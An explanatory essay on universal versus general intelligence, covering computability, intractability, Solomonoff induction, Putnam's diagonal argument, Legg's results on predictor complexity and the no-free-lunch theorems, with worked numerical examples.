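# Universal intelligence as an idealisation: what human intelligence, evolution and hardware show about the limits of general AI

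## General intelligence, universal intelligence and the kinds of limit

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks with finite resources. People disagree about how wide the range must be, but the usual example is human intelligence, and a machine that matched it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Universal intelligence is a much stricter notion, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define as the ability to act well across all computable environments. A closely related idea is the universal learner, an idealised system that would learn any computable pattern given enough data, time and memory. Ray Solomonoff described one in the 1960s. No machine can run it, and the reasons bear on whether the existence of human intelligence, and of the evolution that produced it, shows that people can build AGI.

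People who argue about general intelligence often conflate three claims. The first is that humans have broad intelligence: the same person can learn law, carpentry and Portuguese, though humans did not evolve to learn any of them in particular. The second is that a machine could have intelligence of that breadth. The third and strongest is that a machine could learn anything at all. Each claim needs different evidence. Observing people is enough for the first, apart from disagreement over what counts as broad. The second needs a premise connecting brains to computers, for instance that a brain is a physical system whose work a computer can reproduce with a practical amount of computation. The third is largely a matter of mathematics, and a proof that no machine could learn everything would not rule out AGI of human breadth, since people do not learn everything either. When Demis Hassabis,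 the head of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in public over whether human intelligence is general, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

### Computation and its cost

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) reduced the work of a person calculating with a pencil on squared paper to the operations of a machine. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, a finite number of internal states, and access to one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square determine what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. One of his examples has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. It prints 0 and steps right in the first state, steps right again in the second, prints 1 and steps right in the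 third, and steps right and returns to the first state in the fourth.

Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and then produces the same output as that machine. An ordinary laptop is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory. It can run any program it is given, but it is far from a universal learner, which has to find the right program from data.

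A problem is computable if some program works out the answer and finishes. Multiplication and finding the thousandth digit of π are both computable. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can reproduce the information processing of any physically possible system to any desired precision. The thesis is not a provable theorem, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) notes. But it is the premise that allows results about Turing machines to be applied to brains.

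A computable problem can still be intractable, meaning that the computing resources needed to solve it grow too fast with its size for a solution to be practical. Suppose a method has to try every on/off setting of a row of switches. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, and a computer that tried 10¹⁸ a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches in the same time. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³, and they call the class of such problems P.

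A different sort of machine could not escape the explosion if the Cobham–Edmonds thesis holds. This is the assumption that no physical system has an exponentially large speed advantage over a Turing machine. The OECS describes it as less secure than the Church–Turing thesis, with quantum mechanics as the only likely source of counterexamples. It treats the assumption as safe for brains, which are probably too large and too warm for quantum effects to matter to their computations.

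Many problems have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. One example is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A fifty-country map has about 7 × 10²³ possible colourings, but checking one takes a single pass along the borders. Computer scientists call the class of quickly checkable problems NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Three-colouring is NP-hard, and most specialists believe that no fast method for it exists (in symbols, P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved this.

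NP-hardness also describes only the worst case. The OECS gives the example of Tetris, where certain questions about the best play are hard even to approximate. The proof translates logic problems into sequences of falling blocks that are hard by design. It doesn't establish how well a simple program or a person could handle the random blocks of a real game. Anyone who argues from NP-hardness to a limit on intelligence therefore has to show that an intelligent system will actually meet the hard cases.

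### Simplicity, priors and bias

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because the program has to list every toss. Theories of universal learning rely on this measure because it defines simplicity precisely.

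A prior is the weight that a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees data. Two learners with different priors can apply the same arithmetic to the same data and reach different conclusions. For example, if a coin lands heads five times in a row, a learner that began with a 1 per cent prior that the coin was two-headed and a 99 per cent prior that it was fair should now put the chance that it is two-headed at about one in four. A learner that began at fifty-fifty should put it at 97 per cent.

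Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations to others that fit the data equally well. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, but the formula 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) fits these numbers equally well and gives 34 next. A prior is one way to build in a bias. The design of a neural network is another, and the inherited structure of a brain may be a third.

### Four kinds of limit

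When somebody claims that a machine cannot do a thing, the claim may mean any of the following:

- No program can do it.
- Programs can do it, but at a cost that explodes as the problem grows.
- A program could do it at a reasonable cost, but no learner could find that program from a feasible amount of data.
- This particular machine is too small or too slow.

The limit on learning is the least familiar. A one-line program can open a lock with a thirty-digit code, but a learner that sees only failed attempts can rule out just one of the 10³⁰ possible codes at a time. A faster processor doesn't help, because the learner is short of observations. A better inductive bias might help a great deal if, for example, the owner likes to build codes from family birthdays. Limits of this sort depend on the learner as well as the task, so a result about one learner may not apply to another.

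A machine that is too small or too slow faces a hardware limit, which a faster, larger or more efficient machine running the same method would remove. The other three are algorithmic limits, which remain on any machine. Some apply to only one method, and others to every possible method.

This sorting adapts the classification in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper covers only arguments that language models of the kind behind today's chatbots can never produce language at a human level. It has five categories, and it splits the two about uncomputable and intractable tasks into definite and "may be" versions, because a definite claim needs a proof and a hedged one is a conjecture.

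| Category in Guerzhoy | An argument of that type | Place in the four-way sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | Roger Penrose: Gödel's incompleteness theorems set human reasoning apart from any machine's | No program can do it |
| Intractable | Jerry Fodor: thought requires a solution to the "frame problem", roughly that of working out what a change leaves unaffected | The cost explodes |
| Unlearnable from feasible data | Yann LeCun: human-level language needs a model of the world, which language models lack | No learner could find the program |
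| Too little representational capacity | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert: a single-layer perceptron, an early neural network, cannot represent certain functions | No separate place: an algorithmic limit of one method |
| Category error | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller: training on the form of language alone cannot lead to meaning | Left out |
| (none) | | The machine is too small or too slow |

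Representational capacity no longer has its own row in the table because it is a limit of a particular design. An n-gram model, which predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers, while a few lines of ordinary code can. The table also omits category errors, because whether a process counts as real understanding is a question about what to call it, and even a machine with the best possible outputs would not settle it. The new hardware row is necessary for any comparison between brains, evolution and computers, though not for an argument about which language tasks are possible in principle.

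Guerzhoy reads many of the sceptical arguments as claims about learning, even when they sound like claims about what a model could ever represent. Large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the question becomes whether training will find them. Bender and Koller, for instance, held in 2020 that neither GPT-2 nor any other system trained purely on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind, could do such sums. Guerzhoy allows that putting informal arguments into formal terms loses some nuance, and he places several of them in more than one category, so his labels are best read as proposals about what a sceptic would have to prove.

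Guerzhoy also argues from the existence of people. Suppose that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Since the Earth produced some, either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place here. In the second case, an observation selection effect hides how unlikely the event was, because any observers will find that it happened on their own world. Guerzhoy thinks it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such a fluke. There seems to be a third possibility, though. Intractability is normally a worst-case notion, and evolution only had to succeed on one planet with one set of conditions, which could have been an easy case of a hard problem.

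### Chess and the halting problem

Chess can be solved by a known method, but the method would take too long to carry out. The ordinary game is finite, so a perfect strategy exists, and it can be found by starting from the checkmates and working backwards, labelling each position a win, a loss or a draw. The obstacle is the number of positions. Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* bases its estimate on a random sample of two million positions, which he and many helpers checked to see which could arise in a legal game. A computer that labelled 10¹⁸ positions a second would need about a billion times the present age of the universe to label them all.

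Actual progress stops far short of that. Lichess, the free chess site behind *Op1*, offers complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with exactly seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight. Full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", and a game starts with thirty-two pieces. Lichess has added a partial eight-piece table, restricted to positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way. It holds 1.3 per cent of the legal eight-piece positions but covers roughly half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. A finite system can therefore do well on the cases that arise even when most possible cases are out of its reach.

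By the definitions above, ordinary chess is unsolved because of a hardware limit, even if nobody ever builds the hardware. It may also have a shortcut, since a huge number of positions does not by itself make a game hard. *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess* (Fraenkel, 1996) shows this with a game in which two players take turns subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from a number, and whoever reaches zero wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of 4. If the starting number has a thousand digits, the game has vastly more positions than chess, but a player can still find the right move with one division. In a later note, Fraenkel made the same point with nim, a game of taking tokens from piles, and raised the possibility that chess has an easy strategy nobody has found.

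Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that programs can solve in exponential time. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of such results, specifies that each side has one king, that the numbers of other pieces grow with the board, and that the task is to decide who can force checkmate from an arbitrary position. The generalised game also drops the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so games can last much longer. Proofs of this type translate one problem into another. The lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) show, for example, that a fast method for a toy game called Linear Chess would also solve an artificial "Halting Game" that provably takes exponential time. J. M. Robson obtained the corresponding results for go in 1983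 and for checkers in 1984, according to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018).

Any method for n-by-n chess needs exponential time in the worst case. Unlike the belief that NP-hard problems are intractable, this result does not depend on P ≠ NP. But the theorem only describes how the required time grows with n, so it does not exclude a shortcut on the standard board, where n is 8.

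The halting problem is the task of telling, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. No program can solve it. Suppose one could, and call it H. Use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P as its input. D first runs H to find out whether P would stop if given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever. If H outputs "never stops", D stops. Now run D on its own text. D does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong about D, and no program can solve the halting problem.

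Turing's original version was about whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, and he also showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. His result still allows correct answers in particular cases, such as the program "print 1 and stop", which clearly stops. The result also depends on unlimited memory. A program confined to n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. For physical computers, the problem is therefore computable but intractable.

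A weaker kind of success is possible even with unlimited memory. A procedure can run the program, give "never stops" as a provisional answer, and change it to "stops" if the program stops. It revises its answer at most once and is eventually right, but while the answer is still "never stops", an observer can't in general know whether it will change. Problems that a procedure of this kind can solve are called limit-computable. One example is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints some data. A procedure can estimate it by running all the programs shorter than the best one found so far in parallel, and lowering the estimate whenever one of them prints the data and stops. Some of the others will still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish.

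## The 1960s: Solomonoff's universal predictor and why no machine can run it

The first universal learner is based on the same idea as Kolmogorov complexity, and no machine can run it for a similar reason. Its inventor, Ray Solomonoff, studied physics at the University of Chicago from 1946 to 1950. There, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he discussed inductive inference with Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Solomonoff presented his answer at a Caltech conference in 1960 and published it in two parts in March and June 1964, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*.

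### A weighted vote of every program

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, described several models for predicting the next symbol in a sequence and conceded that he had few rigorous results about them. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the mathematics exact around 1970. In its modern form the method has four steps:

1. Run every possible program on a universal machine that prints 0s and 1s.
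2. Keep the programs whose output begins with the data seen so far.
3. Give each of these a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so that one extra bit of length halves the weight.
4. Predict the next bit by comparing the total weight behind 0 with the total weight behind 1.

In symbols, the weight of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

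where |p| is the length of p. The sum leaves out programs that only add surplus bits to the end of one already in it. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x1) / M(x). The weights have a simple interpretation, since 2^(−|p|) is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses would spell out p.

Suppose that only four programs existed.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
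| A | 3 bits | 01 repeated | 1/8 |
| B | 2 bits | 0 repeated | 1/4 |
| C | 5 bits | 01011 repeated | 1/32 |
| D | 6 bits | 010100 repeated | 1/64 |

If the data are 0101, the second bit rules out B, although B began with the most weight. The remaining weights, in sixty-fourths, are 8 for A, 2 for C and 1 for D. A and D print 0 next and C prints 1, so the probability of a 0 is 9/11, or 82 per cent. If the next bit is 0, that rules out C too. A then prints 1 and D prints 0, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9.

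### The error bound

Suppose now that the data come from a source whose probabilities some program can work out. The source may be deterministic, like the string 010101…, or random, like a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Call it μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total error of his predictor, over an endless run of predictions, is finite. In terms of squared error, and apart from an added constant that depends on the universal machine,

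Σ E[(M's probability of a 1 − μ's probability of a 1)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ).

*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) gives the proof for a slightly different measure of error. Solomonoff's predictor M is equivalent to a weighted average over a class of sources that includes every computable one. The true source μ has weight w in that average, roughly 2^(−K(μ)), so M assigns every string at least w times the probability that μ assigns it. The log loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came up. M's total log loss can exceed μ's by at most −ln w, or about K(μ) ln 2, however long the string grows. The squared gap between M's and μ's forecasts of a bit is at most half of M's expected excess loss on that bit, so summing over all bits gives the bound.

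For a source with a 100-bit description, the total expected squared error is at most about 35. A forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence runs. The theorem does not determine when they will occur.

### What the theorem assumes

This looks like learning from almost no assumptions. The same predictor, unadjusted, would eventually forecast weather records, chess games or the digits of π about as well as anyone could who knew how they were produced, provided that their sources were computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, quotes Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's claim in a standard textbook that the proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the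 past.

But the theorem assumes, among other things, that the source is computable. A sequence whose nth bit records whether the nth program halts has no computable source, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Nobody knows whether nature contains anything of this kind. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to statisticians' computability restrictions.

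One response is to treat the programs as rival forecasters and assume nothing about where the data come from. The log-loss argument works on any string, so Solomonoff's predictor never does worse than a given computable forecaster by more than a fixed amount, even on data that no program could generate. This guarantee is weaker than convergence on the truth.

The other assumption is the choice of universal machine, usually called the reference machine. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and another universal machine might run D from a 1-bit program while the other three lengths stay the same. After the data 01010, the probability of another 0 would then be 80 per cent instead of 11 per cent. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so program lengths on the two differ by at most a fixed number of bits. For a computable source, both predictors therefore approach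 the true probabilities in the long run. But the fixed number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines, and the two predictors can disagree almost completely about any particular string.

Sterkenburg doubts the common claim that Solomonoff's method vindicates Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, because the proof of convergence needs only that every computable source has some weight above zero. Weights of 2^(−length) meet that condition, but so do countless others with no obvious connection to simplicity. The weights do affect the size of the bound, since a source with more weight has a smaller −ln w and so a tighter limit on the predictor's error, but this doesn't show that simple sources are likelier to be true.

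The bound also relies on the learner seeing the true bit after each prediction. The thirty-digit lock of the previous section shows only that a guess is wrong, so the theorem does not help open it.

### Programs that fall silent

The method uses infinitely many programs, but long ones carry so little weight that a good approximation could ignore most of them. Programs that stop printing are a worse problem. If we add to the toy example a 2-bit program E that has printed 0101 and has been running ever since without printing anything more, its weight of 16/64 raises M(0101) to 27/64, because its output begins with the data. If E never prints again, the probability of a 1 is 2/27, or 7 per cent. If E prints a 1 after another billion steps, the probability is 18/27, or 67 per cent. Finding out whether E will print again is the halting problem in another form.

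This shows only that the direct method fails. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no cleverer program could make the same predictions, or others just as good.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was arguing against Carnap, whose programme he took to imply that there could be a "cleverest possible" learning machine. He set two conditions for such a machine. It should eventually detect any computable pattern in its data, since human scientists presumably would, and it should itself be computable, since otherwise no one could follow its method. He proved that no method can meet both conditions.

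A computable predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and outputs a probability that the next one is a 1. We can build a sequence from any such predictor by running it on the sequence so far at each step. If it gives 1 a probability above one half, we write 0. Otherwise, we write 1.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor to try this on. If k of the first n bits were 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1.

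| Sequence so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Bit written | Probability Laplace's rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The result is 101010…, an obvious alternating pattern. Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, because it counts 1s but ignores their order. A programmer could add a check for alternation, but the same recipe would then produce a new sequence that the improved program predicts just as badly.

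The same argument works against any computable predictor. A program can run a copy of the predictor and, at each step, write the bit the predictor considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's predictor does learn them all, so it cannot be computable. This limit is algorithmic, because no program can compute the predictor however much speed or memory the machine has.

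One of Putnam's examples was a law on which exactly the prime-numbered positions in a series are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and he wanted his methods to handle only laws "of finite span", in which the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. This seems a fair defence of ordinary learning machines, because each of Putnam's sequences is tailored to one predictor and there is no particular reason to expect it in nature. But it doesn't work for a universal learner, which by definition has to cope with every computable pattern.

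Putnam also believed that scientists escape the problem. They propose hypotheses and use the first in the queue that fits all the data so far, which eventually leads them to the true computable hypothesis if somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, objects that this method's success depends on which hypotheses enter the queue. If a program supplies them, some computable pattern will be missing, because any program that lists all the computable hypotheses must also list some that fail to give an answer. If human creativity supplies them, nobody has shown that people would eventually propose them all. Putnam's argument therefore gives no reason to think that people are universal learners and machines are not.

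### How complex a general predictor must be

A more limited predictor might learn only simple patterns. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out how complex such a predictor would have to be, given unlimited time, memory and data. He counts a sequence as learned if all the predictions are right from some point on.

The program for Putnam's sequence is only a few instructions longer than the predictor it contains. A predictor with a complexity of 500 bits therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most about 500 bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. A simple predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always outputs 0 can learn sequences that have a long random start followed by nothing but 0s.

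Legg also showed that roughly n bits are enough. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. Writing h down takes about n bits, and the predictor has it built in. To predict bit 1,001, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed 1,001 bits, then copies bit 1,001 from one whose first 1,000 bits match the data. Late enough in the sequence, only the h programs that print forever get that far, so the predictor never waits for a program that has stopped printing.

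A predictor for every sequence up to a million bits of complexity needs at least about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is small for a piece of software. But they have to be the right bits, and no general method computes h. Legg proved a further limit in the style of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent and sufficiently rich system of mathematics, there is a complexity beyond which no predictor can be proved within the system to learn all sequences of that complexity. He put this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine. He concluded that, past some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment.

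Another of Legg's results is more encouraging for prediction in practice. The sequences that need a complex predictor all take an extraordinary amount of computation to generate. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all n beyond some point. That includes any pattern a program could generate in a practical amount of time. But the short predictor works by brute force, running every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each after n bits of data. For n = 50, that comes to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps for one prediction. And if the measure of complexity counts running time as well as length, a version of the original result holds again. For the kinds of patterns that people and machines might meet, then, the binding limit is the amount of computation, and Putnam's theorem doesn't establish how much is needed.

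### Levin's way round the argument

Putnam's recipe works only against a predictor that always answers. Levin's mathematics covers a wider class that includes programs that may never answer, and the recipe fails there because there may be no answer to reverse. Solomonoff's M is the best member of this wider class. If the class contained exactly the possible learning machines, M would be universal in a useful sense, because it would succeed wherever any machine could.

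Sterkenburg argues in his 2018 paper that this escape fails. A program can approach M(x) from below, because each program found to print x adds weight to the sum and is never removed. But a prediction is the ratio of two such sums, and it can rise or fall as both grow, as it does when program E finally prints. Predictions are therefore only limit-computable. If limit-computable predictors count as learning machines, Putnam's recipe works on them too, and Sterkenburg shows that it also works at every further weakening of computability in the standard hierarchy. Taking whatever estimate is available at a deadline does not help either, because if a program sets the deadlines, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor with its own Putnam sequence.

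No single machine learns every computable pattern, although for each computable pattern there is a machine that learns it. Recent work suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to strings of bits. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, return to Carnap's original project of assigning probabilities to sentences, in a language rich enough to include arithmetic. In one leading framework, all truths of arithmetic have probability 1, so an arithmetical formula for the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula can. Mercier and colleagues find that tying the probabilities to what is provable makes them definable, but still not computable.

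### The ideal as a guide to approximation

Solomonoff knew that his predictor was incomputable. In 1997 he defended it as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction, an ideal that practical systems could approximate. The usual approximation limits the programs' length and running time. As these limits are raised, the predictions converge on the ideal. Incomputability alone is a weak objection, because many sciences make good use of ideals that nothing real attains.

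The amount of computation required is a stronger obstacle. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text, yet there are twice as many programs of up to that length as there are settings of the hundred switches in the previous section, which were already far too many to try. Any usable approximation can therefore consider only some of these programs, and the theory doesn't specify how to choose them.

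Sterkenburg points out in his 2026 chapter that any computable predictor, however bad, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some reference machine and some pair of caps. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone argues for a particular machine, which is in effect arguing for an inductive bias. Putnam's argument also applies to every approximation, so each lacks the one property that made the ideal attractive. Sven Neth drew a dilemma from this in 2023. Defenders use approximations to answer the complaint about incomputability, and long-run agreement to answer the complaint about the reference machine. These answers are incompatible because two approximations need not agree in the long run.

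The same question arises for neural networks. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a common compression method can shorten, and noted a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant, but he thinks it identifies one particular bias and that we still need to explain why that bias suits real data.

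A computer can achieve part of the ideal with a finite pool of forecasters, because the log-loss guarantee holds for any pool. If 1,000 forecasters start with equal weights, the combined forecast's total loss exceeds that of the best of them by at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, on any data. The combination is a computable predictor, so Putnam's recipe gives a sequence on which it loses at least one bit at every step. All 1,000 forecasters must also fail on that sequence, because none can beat the combination by more than about ten bits in total. On other data, the combination does well if someone has included a suitable forecaster in the pool.

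## The 1990s: why learning and evolution need assumptions

Anyone who chooses a pool of forecasters assumes that at least one of them suits the data. In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved results that extend this point to all learners and search methods, including those modelled on natural selection. These results became known as the no-free-lunch theorems, because a method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

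### Five cases seen, three unseen

Suppose a learner has to predict whether a bus will be late from three yes-or-no facts: whether it is raining, whether it is a school day and whether it is rush hour. The learner has seen five of the eight possible combinations, and the bus was late in the two rainy cases and on time in the three dry ones. The unseen cases are a rainy school day at rush hour, a rainy non-school day outside rush hour and a dry school day at rush hour. The bus could be late or on time in each, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of outcomes for the unseen cases.

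A learner called Rain predicts that the bus is late whenever it rains. Another, called Contrary, also fits all five observations but predicts the opposite of Rain in the other three cases. For those three, Rain predicts LLO (late, late, on time) and Contrary predicts OOL.

| What happens in the unseen cases | Correct predictions by Rain | Correct predictions by Contrary |
|---|---|---|
| LLL | 2 | 1 |
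| LLO | 3 | 0 |
| LOL | 1 | 2 |
| LOO | 2 | 1 |
| OLL | 1 | 2 |
| OLO | 2 | 1 |
| OOL | 0 | 3 |
| OOO | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

If the eight completions are equally likely, both learners average 50 per cent. So does every other learner, because each of its three predictions is right in four of the eight completions.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved this in general. For yes-or-no questions, any learner A and any incomplete set of observations,

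average over all possible rules f of (A's error rate on unseen inputs when f is true) = 1/2.

If there are k possible answers instead of two, the average error rate is (k − 1)/k, or 90 per cent for ten answers.

Wolpert applied the result to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. The user holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the method that makes the most errors. By Wolpert's measure, each procedure beats the other in equally many situations when the situations are suitably weighted.

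His measure excludes inputs that the learner has already seen, whereas most learning theory includes them. But the conclusion depends mainly on weighting all possible rules equally. Under that weighting, the five observations are no evidence about the other three cases, because all eight completions stay equally likely whatever the learner has seen.

### The same result for search

A search method looks for a candidate with a good score, such as a short delivery route, by using the scores of the candidates it has already tried to choose the next one. Wolpert and Macready (1997) showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods that never repeat a candidate have the same chance of producing any given series of scores, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. Hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring candidate, therefore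 finds high scores no faster on average than hill descending, which moves to the worst.

For example, if each of three boxes either contains a coin or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. Any method of opening two boxes finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements, even if it uses the contents of the first box to choose the second.

The theorem concerns how many candidates a method tries, not how long it takes, so it applies equally to fast and slow computers. It covers only methods that treat the scoring rule as a black box. It does not cover a route planner that uses the map to discard whole groups of routes without scoring them.

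Wolpert and Macready also derived a formula for how well a method does when some problems are more likely than others. The chance that a method gets a desired result is the sum, over all problems, of the probability of the problem times the method's chance of getting that result on it. A method therefore does well if it succeeds on the problems that tend to come up. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, have in this sense fitted the algorithms to the kinds of map that researchers care about. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the corresponding formula for learning.

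### The world as a uniform draw

The main reply to the theorems is that the real world is not a uniform draw from all possible rules. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that, under the uniform assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. They replace the equal weights with Solomonoff's, which favour rules with short programs, and prove that some learner then beats chance.

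Their proof uses a very simple learner. If every label so far is a 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise, it gives whichever constant answer has the better odds. This learner has some advantage because the rule "always 1" has a short program and so keeps a fixed share of the weight, however many inputs there are. They call this result "extremely weak" and make no claim about how large the advantage is.

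A stronger method in the same paper picks the simplest labelling that fits the observations. For example, take the sixteen strings of four binary digits and let the true label be the first digit. If the learner sees the labels of 0000 to 0111, they are all 0, so the simplest labelling is probably "always 0", which is wrong for every remaining string. If it sees a random half of the strings, it will very likely find the true rule. For large problems with a small, randomly chosen share of labelled inputs, Lattimore and Hutter show that the error rate is at most about

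2 × (complexity of the rule in bits) / (number of labelled inputs),

apart from some constants. A rule with a complexity of 1,000 bits and 100,000 labelled inputs would give about 2 per cent. But the method has to find the simplest labelling, and no program can do that in general. It is only limit-computable, like Solomonoff's predictor.

Wolpert had anticipated the complaint about uniform weights. He granted that some algorithms do better than others in practice because the world is not uniform. But he held that a non-uniform world could just as well favour anti-cross-validation, and he showed that the algorithms tie again when their performance is averaged over all possible weightings of the rules. In his view, the user of an algorithm has to show that the true weights favour it.

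In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) reply that the second average needs justification as much as the first. Uniform weights amount to an assumption that learning is impossible, so they are far from neutral, and it is no surprise that all learners tie under them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also see little reason to think that an objective probability distribution over learning problems governs the universe. They conclude that Wolpert has the burden of proof and has not met it.

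### Evidence that real data have shared structure

Whether actual data resemble a uniform draw is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, approached it through compression. At most about one in a thousand strings of any given length has a program even 11 bits shorter than itself, so a uniform draw almost always gives data that cannot be compressed by even that much. Learning then fails because a classifier can only memorise such data. If a million labels come from coin tosses, a classifier that takes 100,000 bits to describe can shorten their description by only about 100,000 bits.

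Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on standard image and tabular data sets, then compressed the networks and used them to encode the labels. For most of the data sets, the encodings were much shorter than the plain lists of labels, so the researchers could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

They also tested whether networks favour simple patterns outside the domain they were designed for. Convolutional networks are designed for images and have a built-in bias towards patterns among neighbouring pixels. The researchers turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures with one pixel per column. These pictures had no spatial structure, but the networks still predicted new cases well, and a mathematical bound based on how far the networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.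 The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, tended to produce simple sequences.

These results support the view that one learner with a mild preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problems. Goldblum and colleagues go further and argue that the no-free-lunch theorems should not affect how people build models. But they used data sets that people had already chosen to collect and label, so their results are better evidence about the problems humans work on than about nature in general.

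Simplicity alone is also not enough for learning. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a secret key into a long stream of bits. Cryptographers believe that some generators are good enough that, without the key, no program running in a practical amount of time can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. A billion bits from such a generator may have a Kolmogorov complexity of only a few thousand bits. Solomonoff's predictor would soon learn to predict them, but a feasible learner would still do no noticeably better than chance.

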